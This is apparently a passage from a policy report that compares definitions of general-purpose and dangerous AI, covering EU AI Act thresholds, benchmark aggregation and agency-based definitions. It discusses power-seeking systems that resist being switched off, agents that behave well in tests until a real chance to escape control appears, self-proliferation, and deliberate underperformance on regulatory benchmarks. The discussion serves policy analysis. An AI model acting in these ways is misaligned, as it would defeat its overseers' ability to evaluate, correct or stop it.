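Burden and colleagues favour a mark around 4.0 because it seems to match what people intuitively call general-purpose, and they name GPT-4o as a model that meets it. But GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their table, which fails. Llama 3.1 405B also fails, while a far smaller model with 14 billion parameters passes. GPT-4o can write, translate, program and discuss almost any subject, so a test that excludes it is too strict for a definition meant to cover several hundred models. On this evidence, a mark of 3.5 would be closer to the law's purpose.

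The third choice is how many abilities have to reach the mark. If all of them must, only models with balanced abilities qualify, and their number falls quickly as the mark rises. Burden and colleagues suggest that three out of four might be enough, because even the best models have an occasional weakness. Several models changed status when the required number of passes was adjusted slightly, so this choice matters more than the kind of average used.

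### One weak score out of four

The averages agreed because each model was either good at all the tested abilities or bad at all of them. The choice of abilities may partly explain this, since a text-only model would have done badly at navigation or sensorimotor skill. Whether or not AI abilities generally rise together, a rule should give sensible answers for a model whose abilities do not.

Suppose a model scores 0.9 on three abilities and 0.1 on the fourth, where 1 is perfect. There are four obvious ways to combine the scores:

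- Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by four, which gives 2.8 ÷ 4 = 0.70.
- Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the fourth root, which gives the fourth root of 0.0729, or 0.52.
- Harmonic mean: divide four by the sum of the reciprocals, which gives 4 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 0.30.
- Minimum: take the lowest score, 0.10.

With a pass mark of 0.5, this model is general-purpose under the first two rules but not under the others. The next table compares it with a second model that scores 0.6 on all four abilities. The last column shows the lowest score a model could get on one ability and still pass with perfect scores on the other three.

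| Rule | Uneven model | Even model | Uneven model's verdict at 0.5 | Weakest fourth score that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.60 | Pass | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.60 | Pass | 0.06 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.30 | 0.60 | Fail | 0.20 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | Fail | 0.50 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the uneven model above the even one, and the other three rules reverse the order. A model with no reasoning ability could pass under the arithmetic mean if it were excellent at the other abilities.

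The minimum is the "and" of the previous section in numerical form, because the lowest score reaches the pass mark only if every score does. The equivalent of "or" is the maximum. For positive scores the rules always fall in the same order:

minimum ≤ harmonic mean ≤ geometric mean ≤ arithmetic mean ≤ maximum

So at any given pass mark, a model that passes under one rule also passes under every rule to its right. The averages are compromises between "and" and "or", with the harmonic mean closer to "and". Burden and colleagues suggest requiring three passes out of four, which amounts to judging a model by its second-lowest score. For the uneven model that score is 0.9, so it passes easily, and it would still pass if its weak score were zero.

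Burden and colleagues recommend the geometric or harmonic mean to a regulator who wants to be "more cautious" about calling models general-purpose, and so to avoid covering models wrongly. A regulator who worries more about missing models would choose the arithmetic mean or require only three passes. The Act's wording gives some support to these more lenient rules, since a "wide range" of tasks need not include every kind of task.

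### Article 51 and the most advanced models

The Act has a second, stricter tier for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their providers must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under the Act's Article 51, a general-purpose model enters this tier by either of two routes:

general-purpose AND (high-impact capabilities OR a Commission decision that its capabilities or impact are equivalent)

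The "and" keeps out every narrow model, including the drug-design tool that proposed toxic molecules.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced models". This test measures how advanced a model is and has no fixed level. The Commission expects the standard to rise as models improve, whereas the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 fixed its standard at the 2024 level.

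In practice, the European Union also relies mainly on a numerical threshold. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that becomes easier to reach each year. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. When it does so, it may use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot avoid the classification by citing its safeguards. Executive Order 14110 had a similar rule for models with technical protections.

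Unless the Commission adjusts the threshold of 10^25 operations, more models will exceed it without coming close to the most advanced models, as those continue to improve. The providers of these weaker models will have good grounds to contest the presumption, and the Commission will then need some way to compare capabilities.

### Ranking models with a basket of benchmarks

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, offered one, also in a study for the Joint Research Centre. Where Burden and colleagues ask how broad a model's abilities are, this method ranks models by overall ability and draws a line through the ranking. The proposed basket has six public benchmarks:

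- MMLU-Pro: multiple-choice questions from many subjects, with ten options each.
- GPQA-diamond: hard science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour.
- MATH-level-5: the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval: short programming tasks.
- SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software, cut to 50 tasks to save money.
- MLE-bench: machine-learning engineering, also in a reduced version.

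The scores have to become one number. Hobbhahn and colleagues use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum on which a group of models differs most. The evaluator makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, rescales the columns so that their averages and spreads match, and computes the weights. In a trial with the first four benchmarks and 33 models, this gave:

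score = 3.27G + 2.60P + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

Here G is the result on GPQA-diamond, P on MMLU-Pro, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1. The weighted sum captured 69% of the variation among the models. With scores put on the same scale, the four benchmarks contributed almost equally, from 23% to 26% each, so the method came close to a plain average. Like any average, the weighted sum lets a high score on one benchmark make up for a low score on another. Hobbhahn and colleagues also describe a simplified version for regulators who want something easier to explain.

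The threshold is the score of a reference model. The study used GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an illustration. Nine of the 33 models scored at least that much, including GPT-4o, and OpenAI's o3-mini came first with 3.11. With o1-preview (2.79) as the reference, only two would have qualified. Choosing the reference means deciding how many models count as "the most advanced", which is not a statistical question. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice to the enforcement authority, adding that by July 2025 a stronger model such as o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic.

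To save weaker models the expense of the whole basket, testing would proceed in stages, with illustrative cut-offs:

1. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro stops there and does not count as high-impact.
2. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%.
3. Those that remain take the other benchmarks and receive an overall score.

On the published results, the first stage would remove 19 of the 33 models, sparing them the later tests. The second stage excludes models that score lower than "40% and 45% respectively" on its two tests, but the proposal does not make clear whether a model must fail one or both. If failing either test is enough, 11 models go on to the final stage, and if a model has to fail both, 13 do. Llama 3.1 405B is one of the two models affected by the wording, because it passed in mathematics and failed in science. All nine models above the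 GPT-4o threshold reach the final stage on either reading.

### When a capable model fails the test

A benchmark rule can badly underrate a capable model. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last with a score of −2.66, while DeepSeek-V3 from the same company came fifth. R1 repeatedly ran out of tokens before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues identify this as a fault in their elicitation and call the whole trial a proof of concept. Under the staged procedure, R1 would have failed the first and cheapest stage with 50% on MMLU-Pro, and nobody would have tested it further.

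The data has other oddities. For example, the smallest Llama 2 model appears to beat GPT-4o on hard mathematics, 73% to 48%. This may be because the study filled in a few missing results with statistical estimates.

The overall ranking was fairly stable. Removing any one benchmark reversed the order of between 18 and 23 of the 528 pairs of models, according to the study's reported correlations. Random errors of five percentage points in the scores left about 96% of pairs in the same order. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes.

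However, a stable ranking does not guarantee a stable classification near the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94 and missed the GPT-4o mark by 0.05. Another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have put it over, a difference well within the range of error the study simulated. For a company in that position, the result could depend on chance variation in a test run.

A company might also want its model to fail the test. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that deliberately poor results would hurt the company's reputation with customers, and they would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. If the regulator obtained a much better result with the same method, its figure would replace the company's. They also recommend revising the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, because a benchmark becomes useless once the top models all approach full marks.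 By their account, HumanEval may have reached that point in May 2025, before the study appeared.

### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It changed the Act's definitions concerning "safety components" and smaller companies but left Article 3(63) unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of that month, still gives 10^23 operations as the indicative threshold for general-purpose models. After the amendments took effect, the copy of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, still listed 10^25 for the upper tier.

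Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the second figure, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Tens of models were expected to pass it within months, but by April the Commission had made no commitment. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list.

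The EU's AI Act favours compute over capability tests. The Commission can add benchmarks to Article 51 by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Unless it does, a provider's duty to notify the Commission depends on the number of operations used to train the model, and benchmark results matter mainly when the provider contests the model's classification.

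## Research definitions of dangerous AI as a combination of traits

The ability test that researchers designed for the European Commission's science service left out planning. Other researchers think planning is a large part of what makes AI dangerous. They worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and nobody can stop or correct it. A model that knows how to break into computers but only answers questions seems less likely to cause this than one that pursues goals for weeks on its own. These researchers therefore define dangerous AI as having both high capability and some form of agency, the ability to act in pursuit of goals.

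### Systems that could seek power

One of the most detailed definitions comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns "APS systems", which have three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
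- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to represent what would happen if it gained or kept power over people and its surroundings.

The definition requires all three traits because power helps with almost any objective. An agent trying to make money will make more with extra computers and influence, and none if someone switches it off. A system without objectives has no use for power, and one without strategic awareness would not recognise that power could help. Advanced capability matters because a weak system that tried to take control would fail.

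Carlsmith compares this danger with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not resist the cleanup, as a planning system might. A system that does not seek power can still do great harm, but only with the power it already has, and people have a better chance of noticing and fixing the problem.

Many familiar systems lack at least one of the properties. A thermostat does not plan. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, does plan, but its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request has produced a plan without pursuing it. A system with strategic awareness would need to understand, about as well as a person does, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people turning it off, and to use that knowledge when planning. Any good chatbot can now discuss such questions, but it is much harder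 to tell whether its answers influence its plans.

The definition doesn't require generality, since "some set of tasks" is enough. It also doesn't require any particular means of acting on the world, so a system that can only answer questions still counts if it chooses its answers as part of a plan.

Carlsmith's definition is the first step in an argument that estimates a risk. The later steps are that people have strong incentives to build APS systems, that safe ones are much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive, that some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage, and that this power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses power, which would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that APS systems become feasible by 2070 at 65% and the chance of the whole sequence at about 5%, and later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The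 original figures imply about a one in 13 chance of catastrophe if such systems become feasible by 2070.

Carlsmith deliberately set the capability standard for APS systems low enough to include some that pose little threat, and doubted that any capability threshold could be both necessary and sufficient for danger. A rule that banned every APS system would therefore cover many that never cause a disaster.

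### Stricter rules for each added trait

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) starts from a similar concern but proposes rules. Aguirre reinterprets AGI, usually short for "artificial general intelligence", as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The table gives the standard for each trait and Aguirre's examples.

| Trait | What counts as strong | Systems that have it | Systems that lack it |
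|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Does many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or can easily be made to | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | Has a wide scope, does tasks it was not specifically trained for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
| Intelligence | Matches human experts at what it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

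Aguirre argues that humans are effective because they combine autonomy, generality and capability, and that an AI system with all three could replace them entirely. A system that lacks any one of these is easier to manage. Without autonomy, it leaves decisions to people. If it is narrow, like a self-driving car, people can write rules for its particular job. A personal assistant may be general and autonomous, but if it isn't very capable, it can do only limited harm.

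The proposed regulations become stricter as more traits are present:

- RT-0 (no strong trait): no requirements.
- RT-1 (one): no requirements for training, but the developer may need an approved safety case before release, depending on the risk and use. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough.
- RT-2 (two): the developer registers with a national authority before training, and needs an approved safety case and independent audits before release.
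- RT-3 (all three): the authority approves a safety and security plan before training. Before release, the developer has to guarantee that the risk is below a set limit and include a kill switch that nobody can remove.
- RT-4 (more than 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use): prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit.

The outright ban depends on compute, while the rest of the scheme depends on traits. Aguirre explains that a prohibition needs the clearest possible definition, but an institution that supervises systems can handle uncertain cases. The essay's campaign website, Keep the Future Human, uses the traits themselves to describe what "must not be built" until people can guarantee it is secure.

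New regulations take time, so Aguirre would change liability law first. The developer of a system with all three traits would have to pay for harm even if the developer had done nothing wrong. The developer could return to ordinary liability, which requires fault, by proving that the system was weak, narrow *or* passive. A system would count as passive only if it would remain so after modest modifications.

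RT-3 requires autonomy and expert-level performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a lower standard than Aguirre's "full AGI". Aguirre reserves that term for systems that match or exceed top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, and knew of no examples in March 2025. The best general-purpose agents now on sale may well qualify as RT-3.

Counting traits can also rank systems in an order that doesn't match their risk. MuZero, which learned to play chess, Go and Atari games, has two strong traits and belongs in RT-2, so its developer would need independent audits. A narrow system with expert knowledge of virology has only one and belongs in RT-1. Aguirre notices the problem with the virology system and suggests moving it to a higher tier. That amounts to adding "or especially risky" to the definition, and MuZero would still be in RT-2.

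### Agents that nobody can test safely

Aguirre would allow even an RT-3 system if its developer could prove it safe. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell argued in *Science* in 2024 that testing cannot prove some agents safe. They were concerned with "long-term planning agents". *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, describes these as advanced systems capable of strategic thought and action over extended periods. The dangerous class again combines two traits, long-term planning and sufficient capability. Cohen and his co-authors would forbid developers to build any agent that has both.

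To find out whether an agent would try to escape human control, testers have to give it an opportunity. A real opportunity makes the test itself dangerous, but a capable agent may recognise a fake one and behave well until it has a real one. Long-term planning makes this worthwhile, since an agent that cares only about the next minute gains nothing from waiting.

For the same reason, a regulator cannot safely decide which agents are "sufficiently capable" by building them and observing them. The proposal would put "stringent controls" on the resources required to build them, so the regulator would have to estimate an agent's capability from those resources before it exists. Any such estimate will have some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold, but if the argument about testing is right, more careful tests of the finished agent would not solve the problem.

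### Capable systems without goals

Two of the same researchers were among those who later proposed something to build instead. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three "pillars":

- Affordances: the actions available to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no way to act on the world.
- Goal-directedness: a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing.
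- Intelligence: knowledge, and the ability to learn and reason with it.

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three traits to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. For example, a narrow agent may be safe because its intelligence covers only one subject. They mainly want to remove goals, because a system without goals could still be highly intelligent.

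An AI system can acquire goals in ways that are easy to overlook. A classifier trained only to fit its observations has no preference about what it reports, but artificially doubling the weight of one category introduces a preference. A language model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed, but it becomes goal-directed when companies train it to follow instructions and win approval from human raters, as they usually do.

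The proposed alternative, "Scientist AI", has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. The world model implies only one right probability for any question, so a perfectly trained machine could not choose an answer for its effect on the world. Users could also ask for a forecast that assumes the machine does not exist, which would prevent a prediction about an election from influencing the result.

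Besides helping human scientists, a Scientist AI could check the actions an agent proposes and block any that are too likely to cause harm. It would have to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent might find a way around it. Bengio and colleagues also hope to use it in research on how to build superintelligence safely.

Scientist AI remains a research plan, and the guarantee applies only to perfect training. Real neural networks only approximate the right probabilities, and researchers had tried the relevant methods only on specialised theories simple enough for small networks. Bengio and colleagues intend to limit both goals and affordances, in case one restriction fails. They also accept that someone could use a Scientist AI to design a biological weapon or, with the right software around it, turn it into an agent. They therefore want laws and international treaties as well as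 technical safeguards.

### Judging capability and assuming the worst

A system that helps someone design a weapon can be dangerous without any goals of its own. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* covers such systems by treating as highly dangerous any model whose capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if people misused it or if it were misaligned (pursued aims its developers did not intend). Extreme harm could mean tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

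The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyberattack, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, developing AI, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Situational awareness includes knowing whether one is in a test, and self-proliferation means escaping and running copies on other computers. Carlsmith requires both planning and awareness, but no single capability on this list is necessary. A model is highly dangerous if it has any combination of them that would be enough for extreme harm. According to the paper, the worst cases will probably involve several capabilities at once, but further research is needed to determine which combinations matter most.

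The definition assumes misuse or misalignment, so a model can be classified without measuring its goals. A developer cannot avoid this classification by claiming that its customers are trustworthy or its model is aligned. Those claims become relevant when the developer wants to release the model, which requires very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will behave as intended.

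The table applies three of the definitions to five simplified cases. For Aguirre's scheme, it gives the strong traits and the resulting tier.

| System | APS system? | Strong traits (tier) | Highly dangerous, assuming misuse or misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | No | Generality, intelligence (RT-2) | No |
| Self-driving car | No | Autonomy (RT-1) | No |
| Personal assistant of limited ability that acts on its own | No | Autonomy, generality (RT-2) | No |
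| Virology expert that only answers questions | No, unless it plans its answers | Intelligence (RT-1, or higher by exception) | Yes, if its help would be sufficient |
| General agent that beats the best humans at research and hacking | Yes, if strategically aware | All three (RT-3) | Yes |

The definitions classify the powerful agent the same way and, apart from the extra scrutiny for MuZero and the assistant, also the less dangerous systems. They differ on the virology expert, whose danger comes from its users, while the combinations were meant to identify systems that might escape human control.

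### Why use a combination at all

A definition based only on capability would be simpler, and it would cover an AI system with expert skill in virology. The main argument for requiring a combination of traits is that each trait is useful by itself. AlphaFold is valuable because it is very good at one task, and a self-driving car is valuable because it acts without a driver. A rule that treated any strong trait as dangerous would cover both, while one that requires all three traits can be very strict about the few systems it covers without burdening the rest of the industry.

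A combination also gives developers a choice about how to make a system safer. Under a capability threshold, a company whose system exceeds the limit has to add safeguards or make the system less capable. Under a combination, it can keep the capability and remove another trait, for example by limiting the system to one field or restricting the actions it can take. Aguirre expects liability to encourage this, since a company that leaves out one of the three traits could avoid the strictest form of liability.

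How much society would lose by waiting to build AGI depends on what it can do with the remaining tools. Aguirre thinks it would lose surprisingly little, because researchers can use narrow AI to make discoveries themselves. He notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. He accepts that some benefits, including medical ones, would arrive later, and that this is a real drawback. But people could still build AGI after waiting, while they may not be able to undo a disastrous mistake.

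This is a good argument for using a combination of traits to address loss of control. The combination is much weaker as a general definition of dangerous AI, because people can misuse a system that has neither autonomy nor goals. A law meant to address both risks would need a separate test for misuse, and would apply to any system that met either test.

### Agency is a matter of degree

The proposals mostly concede the objection that systems cannot be sorted neatly into agents and tools. Bengio and colleagues describe each pillar as a matter of degree, and Carlsmith says the same of strategic awareness. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, an online essay, argues that a system which carries out long-term plans despite obstacles must to some extent be steering the world towards particular outcomes, so one can hardly separate its ability from its goal-directedness.

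A definition can be useful even if its traits are matters of degree, as are capability and the horsepower of a "small" electric motor. But requiring several traits at once creates more chances for error. Suppose a regulator judges each of three traits correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. It will miss a system that has all three traits 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), and wrongly cover a system that has only two about 8% of the time. A developer can also avoid the rule by successfully disputing any one of the three traits.

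The proposals deal differently with the difficulty of judging whether a system has a trait. Aguirre's liability scheme makes the developer prove that a trait is absent, so a system is covered if there is doubt. The compute limit is a backstop in case the judgement about traits is wrong. Because agency comes in degrees, Bengio and colleagues restrict two of its pillars, although restricting one would be enough in theory. Carlsmith accepts the imprecision, which matters less in a forecast than it would in a law.

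Others would measure agency more directly. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) treats the agency of large language model (LLM) agents as a property independent of intelligence, which regulators could measure and control separately. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Actions are easier to observe than goals, but a record of what an agent has done may not reveal what it would do with more freedom. If the online essay is right, regulators may be unable to reduce an agent's goal-directedness very far without also making it worse at long tasks.

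### Agency is what customers want

A harder problem is that companies have good reasons to build agents. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk published in April 2025, Bengio described a "huge commercial incentive" to build them, because AI needs longer-term planning to replace people in some jobs. Aguirre thinks employers will pay far more for a replacement worker than for a tool that makes an existing worker more productive. Wages are a substantial part of the world economy, which is worth about $100 trillion a year, so even a fraction of them would be an enormous market.

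Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect systems that plan and understand their strategic situation:

- They are useful, since running a business or a research project involves choosing actions for their results.
- Training a general agent and then adapting it may be the cheapest way to automate many tasks, even those that do not need an agent.
- Planning may develop by accident in a sufficiently sophisticated system, and its developers may not notice.

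Carlsmith gives the most weight to usefulness, but also warns against assuming that AI must do a task the way humans do it. People might once have expected a self-driving car to need a broad understanding of the world, but the cars of 2021 managed with very little. Translation and protein classification do not seem to need planning. Carlsmith would be substantially reassured if agents turned out not to be uniquely useful. Five years later, companies are selling agents for more and more kinds of work, so there is less reason to expect that outcome.

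Aguirre's claim that society would lose little without AGI does not fully answer this objection. A company chooses what to build based on its own profits, and the most profitable system may be the one that replaces the most workers. The essay therefore relies on liability to make the risks of such a system expensive for its developer. Strict liability might work for ordinary accidents, but no company could pay for a catastrophe, and Aguirre accepts that regulation has to prevent the largest risks.

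Bengio and colleagues also doubt that companies or countries will hold back alone while rivals continue, and they see global coordination as the only solution. They hope a safer way to get many of AI's benefits would make an agreement easier to reach. In case it does not, they designed Scientist AI so that it could also supervise agents that others build anyway.

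## What goes wrong when a listed trait is missing

Carlsmith and Aguirre both require a system to have several traits at once. A law that uses a list like theirs to define dangerous systems implies that every trait on the list is necessary for danger. A single dangerous system that lacks one of the traits disproves this, however many other systems fit the list.

A defender of such a list could reply that it describes only one kind of danger, as Carlsmith's does. That reply is weaker when a law uses the list and has no other rule for the systems the list leaves out.

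### Several routes to the same harm

Suppose that a certain harm requires expert knowledge and someone to act on it. The system could act on the knowledge itself, if it is autonomous enough, or a willing human could do so. The harm is then possible if there is:

knowledge AND (autonomy OR a willing human)

This is logically the same as:

(knowledge AND autonomy) OR (knowledge AND a willing human)

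Each bracket is a set of traits sufficient for the harm. A law that defines dangerous systems by "knowledge and autonomy" covers only the first set, so it misses any system that needs a person's help to do the harm.

Knowledge is necessary in this example because it appears in both sets, while autonomy appears in only one and so is not. Drafters can check any "and" list by writing out the sufficient sets and requiring only the traits they all share. If the law covers several different harms, the sets may have no trait in common, and the definition will need an "or".

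The willing human is an awkward element because no test of the system can reveal whether one exists. A regulator might assume that such a person will eventually use any widely available system, which reduces the formula to knowledge alone. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* similarly assumes misuse. This assumption seems prudent for a model anyone can download, but less so for one that only a few vetted laboratories can use.

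Even "knowledge and a willing human" may be too short a list. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the risk also depends on the user's expertise, access to laboratory tools and materials, and the safeguards in place. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) discusses a randomised trial in which Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The models dated from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence of what current ones could do, but it suggests that knowledge from a chatbot was not enough at the time. Practical skill probably belonged on the list as a third element.

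### When the missing trait is irrelevant

Only general-purpose models can enter the EU AI Act's stricter tier for systemic risk. This requirement is questionable because generality has no obvious connection to some of the harms the tier is meant to prevent. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues describe AI tools for biology as "narrow but highly capable" and warn that people could misuse them at several steps in developing a weapon.

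*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) tests the Act on one such tool, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but the developer offers the larger ones only through its service.

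ESM3 can perform many protein tasks, and it has more than a billion parameters, which is a sign of generality under one of the Act's recitals. But the test in the Commission's guidelines is whether a model can generate language, or images or video from text. Qureshi and colleagues take "language" to mean human language, which rules ESM3 out, and they conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate the model.

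They also write that even the smallest version used 1.07 × 10^24 operations in training, ten times the Commission's threshold. This looks like a mistake. The usual formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report. To reach the reported figure, the model would have had to go through its data about 165 times. The figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. The downloadable version therefore probably fails the compute part of the test as well as the language part.

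The Act does seem to have been written with biological models in mind. The annex that guides the Commission's decisions on systemic risk mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, and a recital mentions lower barriers to weapons development. But both passages apply only to general-purpose models, so they don't cover a biological model that lacks the required generality.

It is uncertain how dangerous ESM3 is. Qureshi and colleagues judge that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they relied on the model's documentation and did not measure the effect. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. ESM3 is therefore weak evidence that a dangerous narrow model exists today. It is more useful as an argument against the definition, because a future protein model could become much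 more dangerous without gaining any ability to write essays or translate.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies:

- The Commission could interpret "generality" broadly enough to include ESM3 and then designate it as a systemic risk.
- It could revise its guidelines, for example by accepting generality within a single field such as protein biology.
- The EU could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a model that is not general-purpose.
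- Other laws could deal with biological models, such as export controls or rules on biotechnology.

They prefer to combine the first two because neither needs new legislation. Only the third removes the faulty "and". A broad reading of "generality" would stretch the term and leave the "and" in place. It could also bring harmless scientific models into the Act's lower tier.

### When something else supplies the trait

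A model may lack an ability that the system around it has. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. ("Harness" is another word for scaffolding.) Six leading models differed by only 4.9 percentage points with the same standard scaffold, so changing the scaffold affected the score more than changing the model. The largest gap the paper reports between scaffolds is nearly 48 points, for OpenAI's o4-mini on a different benchmark.

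Scaffolding could produce these numbers by giving a model new abilities, or only by making it more reliable at things it could already do. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two by giving models many attempts at each task. If better scaffolding helps on the first attempt but the original setup solves the same tasks given more attempts, the improvement is mostly in reliability.

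On hard questions that required combining facts from several documents, the original setup solved 70.7% within 128 attempts. Improved scaffolding solved between 70.7% and 73.2%, while a larger model with the original scaffolding solved 78.0%. Scaffolding helped more on hard tasks that involved operating simulated apps, but even there it at best matched a version of the model with higher reasoning effort.

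Sometimes the scaffolding did supply missing information that the model was already able to use. One question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original software repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The improved version searched for a name from the first search, found the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

*Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that the benefit of complex scaffolding generally shrinks as models improve. These results suggest that scaffolding is most likely to change a model's classification when the model is already close to a threshold. But better reliability can amount to a new ability. For example, if the steps of a 20-step task are independent, a model that completes each step 95% of the time finishes the whole task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time.

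Another model can also supply the missing trait. A general-purpose agent may be poor at designing proteins, and a protein model can't plan a project or explain its results to a beginner. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven language-model agents were able to select biological tools and begin using them, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that the combination may have capabilities that don't show when evaluators test either part alone. A law that covered only models with both generality and specialist skill could exclude the agent and the tool, even though together they have both traits.

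### When later training adds the trait

Developers and users can also change a model after its original training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed methods such as fine-tuning, tool use and better prompting, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement as each. Most of the methods improved models as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

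The estimates come from published results on particular benchmarks, so they don't show that any trait can be added this cheaply. Still, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reasonably concluded that policy may need to anticipate such improvements. A regulator's finding that a model lacks a trait at release may not stay true, particularly if anyone can download the model and train it further.

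The model's purpose may also change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that adapting a system for a high-risk use can move it into a higher risk tier under the Act.

### When a group has the trait

A group of agents may have a trait that none of its members has. For example, agents that can each work for only an hour before losing track of the task could together carry on for weeks if each leaves good notes for the next. A test of how long one agent can work would show no long-term autonomy.

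Traits can also be spread across a group. One agent may have the knowledge and another the ability to act. A definition that asks for "an AI system with knowledge and autonomy" then gives different answers depending on what counts as the system:

- Applied to each agent, it asks whether any single agent has both traits, and the answer is no.
- Applied to the group, it asks whether the group has both traits, and the answer is yes if the agents can work together.

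If the harm depends on what a group of agents can do together, the relevant abilities are the group's. But not every collection of agents should count as a system, since two agents that never communicate cannot combine their abilities. A sensible definition would include agents that share a task and exchange information. It would also have to specify who is responsible when different companies run them.

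### "Could be easily modified to exhibit"

Executive Order 14110 dealt with missing traits by including models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous performance. This works well when a little further training would add the missing trait, because a developer can't avoid the definition by leaving that training out.

This creates uncertainty because "easily" depends on who is doing the modifying. A change that takes an expert team a week may be impossible for a beginner. The developer also has to show that something cannot happen. In a study of modified models for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues reported that they knew of no technique for calculating in advance the most that a given amount of fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour. They doubted that one would appear soon.

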